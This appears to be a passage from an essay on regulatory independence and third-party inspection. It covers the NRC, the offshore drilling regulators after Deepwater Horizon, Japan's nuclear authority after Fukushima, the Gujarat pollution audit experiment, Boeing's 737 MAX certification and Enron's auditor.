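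No radiation release from an American commercial reactor has demonstrably killed a member of the public since the AEC was split in 1975. None had under the AEC either, so we can't tell much from this record about whether the split helped.

In May 2025 President Trump accused the NRC of the opposite fault. In his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he noted that companies had completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the costs, such as pollution from other sources of energy. One would expect that bias in an agency that gets no credit for output. But the counts don't show how much of the decline the NRC caused. Growth in electricity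 demand slowed after 1973, construction costs and interest rates rose, and utilities canceled dozens of reactors, including some with construction permits.

Under the order, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Congress had already moved in this direction in 2024, when it told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Trump added deadlines of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing reactor can keep running. Limits on the hourly fees that the NRC can charge applicants would enforce these deadlines, so a late review would cost the agency money. The deadlines may well remove needless delay, but meeting them is also easier to check than safety, which nobody can check until it fails.

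Trump also told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Departments had already addressed in testing a reactor design. Because the Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work, this would let a promoter's findings replace part of the regulator's review. The NRC was more cautious in its version. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies may use the departments' test data, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

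In June 2025 the president also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner and former chair whose term ran until 2029. The e-mail gave no reason, but a White House spokeswoman later said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC began, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, concerns the same power of dismissal. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, objected that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay the industry's expansion.

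Trump had given the NRC until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting its rules. The rule on test data, which the NRC announced on October 22, was the first major change to its reactor regulations that it had finalized under the order. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the committees that fund the agency, counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They were particularly concerned about a proposal to drop the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds instead. They supported efficient regulation but asked whether anyone had examined the combined effect of so many changes. They also asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed, which regulators rarely have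 to say in advance.

In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts that reviews reactor safety, to concentrate on new designs and serious safety issues. The panel's own chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). At a conference in June, NRC chair Ho Nieh defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that fast-growing demand for power required quicker licensing, as Acharya (2026) reported in *Independence does not mean isolation*. Nieh may be able to deliver both autonomy and quicker licensing, but the NRC again has a duty to help the industry grow, even without being merged with the Energy Department.

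### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated American offshore drilling until 2010. He gave it responsibility for collecting the government's oil and gas royalties and for all offshore leasing and regulation. The US Geological Survey had collected the royalties for decades, and an official inquiry found that its failures cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes broad support for the consolidation. A House of Representatives committee blamed the earlier division of offshore work between two agencies for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

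On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for nearly three months. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. In January 2011, it reported that mixing different duties at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals". Politicians who wanted lease revenue and companies that wanted quick permits pushed the agency to put development ahead of safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission as saying that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

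The agency's rules and budget had also fallen behind the industry. In the 20 years before the spill, the MMS's budget for offshore work shrank or stayed flat while deepwater production in the Gulf of Mexico boomed. No rule required a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is properly sealed, and the rig's crew misread such a test before the blowout.

Obama's interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the breakup of the MMS a month after the explosion. Royalty collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later the department divided the rest into two bureaus, both still under the interior secretary. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leased the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement policed the drilling.

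The National Commission called Salazar's plan a significant improvement but said it didn't fully protect safety from the pressure for production and revenue. It wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency within the department. The president would appoint the agency's director to a five- or six-year term, subject to Senate approval, and the director would need an engineering or technical background. The House passed a bill to reorganize the agencies in July 2010, but it never became law, so the secretary's order remained the basis for the new structure.

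### Carrigan's challenge

Carrigan thinks the breakup changed very little. Royalty staff already worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff near the Gulf, and critics had complained for years about how poorly the two groups cooperated. Leasing and safety staff worked closely together both before and after the split. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the two new bureaus still shared a computer system and an office building in New Orleans. A task force had identified 49 links between their work that the bureaus needed to preserve. A senior official told the GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle issues with the other bureau.

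Carrigan also argues that the MMS leaned toward production because elected politicians and the public wanted it to. He counted the non-budget congressional hearings at which staff of the MMS or its successors testified. One hearing could cover several topics.

| Period | All hearings | Regulation | Environment | Leasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 | 41 | 25 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
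| 2010 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Regulation came up in 22 hearings between 1982 and 1995 but in only one over the next 14 years, and that one mostly concerned drilling on land. There were fewer hearings overall in the later period, but regulation's share of them also fell, from 29% to about 2%. The early figures may overstate Congress's normal interest, since the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill prompted many of those hearings. If so, Congress had already lost interest after one disaster.

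Opinion polls moved in the same direction. In 1990 Americans told Gallup by nearly four to one that they would protect the environment even if the economy suffered. By early 2010, those who put economic growth first led by 15 percentage points. When Gallup asked people to choose between energy production and the environment, the environment led by 16 points in 2001, but energy led by 7 in March 2010. Presidents of both parties favored more offshore drilling. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Offshore operations had spilled only about 121,000 barrels in the previous 35 years, which gave him some grounds for saying so, but Deepwater Horizon spilled 40 times as much in three months.

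The disaster changed public opinion only briefly. A month into the spill, Gallup found that Americans favored prioritizing the environment over energy production by 16 points. By March 2011 they favored energy by 9, its largest lead since Gallup began asking the question. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* together published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and over 200 in May. By August, a month after BP capped the well, coverage was approaching its usual level. In December 2010 Salazar removed large areas from the government's leasing plans, but in January 2012 Obama announced that he would open more than 75% of the country's potential offshore oil and gas resources.

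Carrigan considers the breakup useful because it was mostly symbolic. It satisfied the demand for action without committing the country to a policy it would soon stop wanting, and it left Congress free to return to its older plan of uniting oil and gas agencies to improve royalty collection. Before the spill, none of the bills to reorganize the MMS had proposed breaking it up. In effect, Carrigan credits the breakup with quasi-option value, the value of keeping later choices open.

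### Weighing the two accounts

The commission's evidence supports much of what Carrigan says about the source of the pressure. Under several administrations, the MMS tried to require companies to manage safety risks through a formal system, but it gave way to industry opposition each time. It also proposed that companies report more data on accidents, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that this would cost too much. An agency that put revenue ahead of safety would hardly have kept proposing such rules. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same companies and the same budget office. The commission wrote that responsibility was "best not assigned to MMS alone", in a passage that a blog reposted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

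The crowding out seems to have been strongest among the people who watched the agency. From 1986 to 2009, the GAO wrote 34 reports on the MMS's revenue collection and only 7 on its offshore management. The Project on Government Oversight published five reports on the agency after 1995, and its director, Danielle Brian, told Congress that they had dealt mainly with lost royalties (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). Until a well blew out, auditors could put a dollar figure on missing royalties but not on weak drilling rules.

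Carrigan's claim that the split changed little is less well supported. The GAO did its study within a year of the final separation, which was too soon to see whether the two agencies would develop different priorities. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that having a separate bureau automatically put a safety official in the regular meetings with the department's leaders. Before that, offshore safety had mostly come up after something went wrong. A study of work processes could easily miss this benefit.

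The polls are also weak evidence that the public accepted lax regulation. Gallup asked people to choose between the environment and economic growth or energy, not whether they wanted untested wells. Someone who favors more drilling may also expect the government to prevent blowouts. If public attention to safety lasts only a few months, that is a reason to build an agency that can work without it. Carrigan uses this fading attention to argue for leaving choices open, but it supports the commission's case for a fixed term and a separate law at least as well.

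The timing of the new safety rules supports Carrigan on one point. The department made safety management systems compulsory in October 2010, a year before the safety bureau opened. The idea dated back to the early 1990s, but the department adopted it only after the spill. The bureau strengthened the requirements in 2013, when most of the public had stopped paying attention. So the outcry was enough to get the first rules passed, and the bureau may have helped to keep the work going.

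### Putting leasing and safety back together

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. Royalty collection stayed in a separate office, so the merger restored only part of the old MMS.

The department gave its reasons for the merger in the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* (2026). It said that two bureaus needed separate executives, computer systems and support staff for employees who often worked in the same buildings, and that a single bureau could move experts to where they were needed. Under the order, the safety rules adopted since 2010 would remain in force, and the new director would have to expand and modernize the inspection program and report on it within a year. The department also said the merger would help it advance the administration's priorities of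 "energy dominance" and critical minerals.

On the old conflict of interest, the department argued that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to mistakes by companies, not to the way the MMS was organized. The National Commission did blame the blowout on mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, but it also found that the agency's conflicting duties had weakened the oversight that might have caught those mistakes.

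Critics fear that leasing will again come before safety. Andrew Hartsig of the Ocean Conservancy, an environmental group, told Northey and Stevenson he worried that enforcement would "take a backseat" in a culture focused on production. Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the federal response to the spill, argued that safety rules are supposed to slow things down. In July, senior Democrats asked the GAO to investigate whether the department was removing a "firewall" between development and safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), an article reposted by Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

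James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for the energy industry, said that oil companies had not pushed for the merger and that the idea had been around since 2011. If Noe is right, the merger would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires action by the industry, though it could still weaken oversight. Cruickshank thinks a merged agency can make safety a high priority if its managers want to. He may well be right, but the structure would offer little protection under managers with other priorities.

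The new agency soon showed its interest in development. Within a week it had published a proposed notice for leasing offshore minerals, as Schuler (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*. In early August the department proposed easing safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic. According to Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, the Trump administration had already tried this once, while the two bureaus were still separate, so the merger should not be blamed for the Arctic proposal.

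Separation hadn't protected the bureaus from staff cuts either. They employed about 1,500 people under President Biden but about 1,000 by April 2026, and the administration proposed cutting that to 874. In late 2025 the top offshore safety regulator in Alaska wrote that cuts had left the office there "below sustainable levels". After the press reported this, the administration put the official on leave. Burgum told Congress in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and that centralizing support staff would help provide them. The number of inspectors in a year or two will be better evidence of the merger's effect than the organization chart.

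### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan hardly separated promotion from policing. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check the agency's work but had few powers.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In July 2012, an independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

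Kurokawa's inquiry found that since 2006 both TEPCO and the regulators had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could knock out all its power, but the regulators did not make the company act. Regulators had earlier told power companies that they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked the companies to write the justification. Some of this might have happened even with a separate agency, because the regulators depended on the companies for expertise. The inquiry warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

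In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Parliament attached it to the environment ministry, gave its five commissioners fixed terms, and restricted its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Unlike the American offshore split, this restriction addresses where officials expect to work next.

The authority has been much stricter than its predecessor. In 2013 it issued new safety standards and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025, though lawsuits, local opposition and the cost of upgrades also kept reactors closed. From 2021 to December 2023, the authority barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures. In 2024 it refused permission for a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active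 fault underneath, its first such refusal. The old agency probably would not have treated a utility this way. But Fukushima also changed what the public would tolerate, so the new structure is not the only reason for the stricter regulation.

Parliament has since partly reversed this separation. After 2012, reactors could run for 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. A law passed in 2023 transferred control of that limit from the nuclear authority to the industry ministry and allowed companies to exclude some of the years a reactor stood idle from the total. The authority kept its power to inspect aging reactors and stop unsafe ones, and most of its commissioners considered the limit a matter of energy policy. One of the five, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change, saying that it did not make anyone safer. His dissent didn't stop the law, but it let the public see that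 the authority's experts disagreed, which is one practical benefit of a separate body.

### What a split buys, and for how long

A separate agency seems worth having because it gives someone the job of arguing for safety and a place to do it from. Cruickshank's account of the meetings in Washington and Ishiwatari's vote in Tokyo are examples. A separate agency also costs little compared with a major accident. But separation does not provide money, expertise or the will to refuse, and it did not stop elected politicians from wanting more production in any of the three cases. Congress ignored offshore regulation for 14 years, and a separate safety bureau would probably have spent those years short of staff and support.

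How long a split lasts depends partly on who made it. An interior secretary divided the MMS by order, and a later secretary recombined leasing and safety with a four-page order. Only another act of Congress could merge the NRC with the Energy Department, and the two have remained apart for over 50 years. Needing an act of Congress protects the NRC's existence more than its priorities, since Trump changed its stated mission, its deadlines and one of its commissioners without altering its legal structure.

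Reformers who want a split written into law have little time after a disaster. Press attention to Deepwater Horizon had mostly faded within four months, and the bill that passed the House that summer went no further. Carrigan's warning about laws made in a panic deserves some weight, because the MMS was itself a hurried response to a scandal. But a law that only creates a separate safety agency commits the country to little, since it doesn't set how much oil to drill or how many reactors to build. A later legislature can also repeal it, though only by a public vote.

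## Who inspects, and who pays the inspector

A separate safety agency still has to find out what happens inside the firms it oversees, and few agencies have the staff to do this themselves. The pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, was responsible for about 20,000 plants when economists began studying it in 2009. In 2019 the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all its certification work itself.

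Regulators therefore let others do much of the inspecting. A factory hires an environmental consultant, a listed company hires an accounting firm, and an aircraft manufacturer assigns some of its own engineers to check designs on the FAA's behalf. This moves the cost from taxpayers to the firm and brings in people who often know the technology better than officials do. It also gives the firm a say in who inspects it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor directly.

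### When it pays to shade a report

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has broken a pollution limit. An honest report may cost the auditor that client, and perhaps other clients who prefer someone lenient. Let V be the value of this future business, p the chance that somebody catches a false report, and L what the auditor would then lose in fines, reputation or the right to practice. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the report when

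V > pL

If the chance of detection p is 0.2, the penalty L must exceed five times the client's value V to keep the auditor honest. For a client worth $10,000, that means a penalty of more than $50,000. If the chance of detection is 1 in 100, the penalty must exceed $1 million, which may be more than a small audit firm owns. Severe penalties therefore achieve little when nobody checks the reports.

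An auditor who invents the figures also saves the cost of measuring. If that saving is c, the condition becomes V + c > pL, so an auditor can gain by lying even with no future business at stake. The formula leaves out conscience, which many auditors presumably have, but a firm that can choose its auditor can look for one with fewer scruples.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit scheme in 1996 because the pollution board's own inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and reported to the plant and the board. To limit conflicts of interest, the court barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

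In practice the board barely reviewed the reports because it didn't trust them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were often not taking all the measurements. V was high and p was close to zero.

In 2009 the economists, working with the board, took all 473 plants that qualified for this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half to follow new rules for two years:

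- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool of money raised for the study, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements, known as backchecks, of a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

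Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the backchecks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the backchecks found only 19% there. Some plants were much cleaner than the auditors had reported, and got no credit for it. Proving a very low reading takes real sampling, so auditors who skipped that work wrote down a safe figure just under the limit.

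Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some remained, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose and pay them, so the effect was not simply due to the new rules attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When the economists compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules.

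About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less robust than the one on false reports. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the economists cap the most extreme readings.

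Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because they expected the board to act on accurate reports. The board threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

### Four changes that need each other

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four at once. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for reliable estimates. Each change would probably also do much less without the others.

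| Change | Effect on the auditor's choice | How it could fail alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | Removes most of V | The fee might not cover real measurements |
| Fixed fee from a pool | Pays for the work and gives the auditor more to lose | Auditors could keep the money and still take side payments |
| Backchecks | Raise p | A reputation for leniency would still win clients |
| Accuracy pay | Makes a false report costly at once | Nobody could measure accuracy without backchecks |

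Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus took effect. This suggests that the bonus caused the increase, assuming nothing else changed for those plants at the same time.

Backchecking only 20% of readings can also be a strong deterrent, because an auditor who lies repeatedly will probably be backchecked on at least one false reading. If an auditor files false readings at ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one of those plants is backchecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single mismatch proves little, because pollution varies from day to day and the typical backcheck came ten days after the audit, so the bonus formula averaged over nine pollutants.

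The economists tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and the cleanup cost includes only equipment.

### What Gujarat kept

The board adopted most of the package. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study, the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 with random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic experts. 3ie does not list an accuracy bonus among the changes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that plants pay the fixed fee but software picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any discretion.

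India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found problems with the scheme, which it described in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report. The board was still assigning the auditors, but of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, only six calculated the total quantity of air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. Readings in the reports did not match those from the board's inspections and the plants' continuous monitors. The public could not see the reports. Meanwhile, the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, although its cumulative permits had grown from about 21,000 in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020.

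The state government replied that its limits apply to concentrations rather than total quantities. This is a reasonable defense of the missing calculations, but it doesn't explain the mismatched readings, which might reflect false audits, bad inspections or faulty monitors. The national auditors compared records and took no fresh samples, so their findings can't show whether audits stayed as honest as they were in 2010. They do show that a well-designed system for choosing auditors can stay in place even when the staff needed to use the results are gone.

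In August 2025 India's government issued rules that extend random assignment of environmental auditors to the whole country. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, with written reasons. That could work like a backcheck, or it could let an official under pressure suppress a damaging audit. Publishing both reports would help outsiders tell which had happened, but Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that the rules do not require it. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, told Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* that audit findings often go unused.

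### Choosing auditors at random, but not targets

The same economists also tested whether Gujarat simply needed more inspections. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. They reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) that compliance rose only slightly. When the board decided where to inspect, it visited half of all plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The economists' model suggests that an inspection the board chose to make cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

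Randomly assigning auditors to plants therefore helps, because it breaks the link between auditor and client. Randomly choosing which plants to visit wastes effort if the regulator's officials know something about where the trouble is and want to find it. But a captured official would abuse the freedom to choose targets, so some random visits are worthwhile as a check on the officials.

A later experiment in Surat relied less on visiting inspectors. Plants installed devices that continuously sent readings of their particulate emissions to the board, and half of the plants joined a market that required them to hold permits for what they emitted. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, found that the market functioned well. According to ThePrint, plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under the ordinary rules, and about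 99% of them met their obligations, compared with 66% of the others. Continuous readings give a lenient auditor less influence, but someone still has to check that the devices are accurate.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The FAA has relied on private designees for decades. In 2004 the GAO reported that designees did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing and deal with them directly. In 2009 Boeing joined the Organization Designation Authorization program, under which the company chose the engineers and they reported to its own managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to do this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

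The 737 MAX was an update of Boeing's best-selling airliner. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings from this sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

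By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A House committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing knew of the danger early. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the MCAS flight-control software and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency, and no rule clearly required them to. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

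Boeing also withheld information about how the software had changed. Its engineers had designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers but later extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. In a 2021 settlement that let it avoid trial, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. The group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and did not require simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, or $150 million off its first order. A jury acquitted one of the technical pilots of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

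Delegation may not have caused this failure. The FAA's own staff made the decision about training, and they got it wrong because they relied on Boeing for the facts. Even if the FAA had employed every certification engineer itself, it would still have depended on Boeing for information about simulator tests and design changes, much as McCarty's model of complex industries predicts. A committee of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that more FAA involvement would not necessarily have produced a safer result. But a separate review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, and that with a better understanding its specialists would probably have examined the software more closely.

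Lack of information was only part of the problem. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Despite the MAX, delegation has a good record. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, flying many aircraft that manufacturers' own engineers had helped to certify. Those engineers often know a system better than anyone at the FAA, and they can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. If the FAA tried to hire 10,000 people, it would have to recruit many of them from manufacturers, and it might end up with less experienced staff checking work they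 understood less well. The stronger complaint is about who chose these engineers and what happened to their careers if they objected.

### What Congress changed, and where delegation stands

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer picks for this work and assign its own advisers to talk with them directly. Managers who interfere with the people doing this work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions behind that feature, including those about how pilots will react.

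These changes raise p and L, but V stays high because Boeing still pays the engineers and decides their promotions. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit to make retaliation harder, but that opportunities for retaliation remained. The month before, a plug filling an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers and found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

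In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of that accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee, trying to keep to the company's delivery schedule, had pressed one of these delegated inspectors to approve a 737 MAX that the inspector had found did not meet the standards. The inspector's refusal is evidence that delegation can work. The proposed fine is less encouraging because it is so small, equal to about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue.

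The FAA has nevertheless returned some authority to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authorization for three years. Since late September 2025 it has also let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX and 787 planes in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issue them in the other weeks. Previously, only the FAA had issued these certificates, since 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787. Fewer reported defects in Boeing's weeks than in the FAA's would be a warning sign. But this comparison is weaker than a backcheck, because Boeing knows in advance whose week it is and they inspect different planes.

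### Enron's auditor

Company auditing had the same problem on a larger scale. Enron, a Texas energy-trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief ran, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the Enron account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

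The formula predicts that Andersen, as a firm, would be honest. Ten years of Enron's fees at the 2000 rate would have been $520 million, before any costs. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion a year, so even if the chance of detection was only 0.2 and the loss was a single year's revenue, pL was nearly $1.9 billion. In fact Andersen lost everything, because clients left after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, long after the firm had collapsed.

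The Houston partners who handled the Enron account had different incentives from their firm as a whole. Their income and standing depended heavily on Enron, while colleagues around the world would share the damage from a scandal. A penalty on a firm deters the people who write its reports only if the firm passes the risk on to them. Boeing's engineers had a similar problem, because honesty was in the company's long-term interest but could harm their own careers.

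Accounting firms had reviewed one another's work since the 1970s, a kind of backcheck. But each reviewer knew that another big firm would later review it, which gave it a reason to be lenient. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report as Enron was collapsing.

### Backchecks for accountants

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body overseen by the SEC. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine or bar auditors. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms do not choose or pay their inspectors.

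The act did less about V. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the partner in charge to change every five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. But the company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm for decades. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairs testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this requirement. A reasonable argument against copying Gujarat too closely is that an auditor needs time to learn a large company's books, so the economists suggest that assignments lasting several years might suit financial audits better.

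The evidence that PCAOB inspections help is fairly good. Phillip Lamoreaux studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that blocked its inspectors. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that the more than 600 small audit firms that left the market after 2002 tended to be the worse ones. Lamoreaux's comparison is the most convincing of the three, because Congress changed many other rules for American companies at the same time, and those changes could also explain the other two findings.

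PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so these rates are weak evidence about the typical audit. An opinion can also be correct even if the auditor gathered too little evidence for it.

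Inspections also lose their value if auditors know in advance which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left it. They then improved the files for those audits. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. In this case, the revolving door reduced p to almost nothing for the audits that were not on the list.

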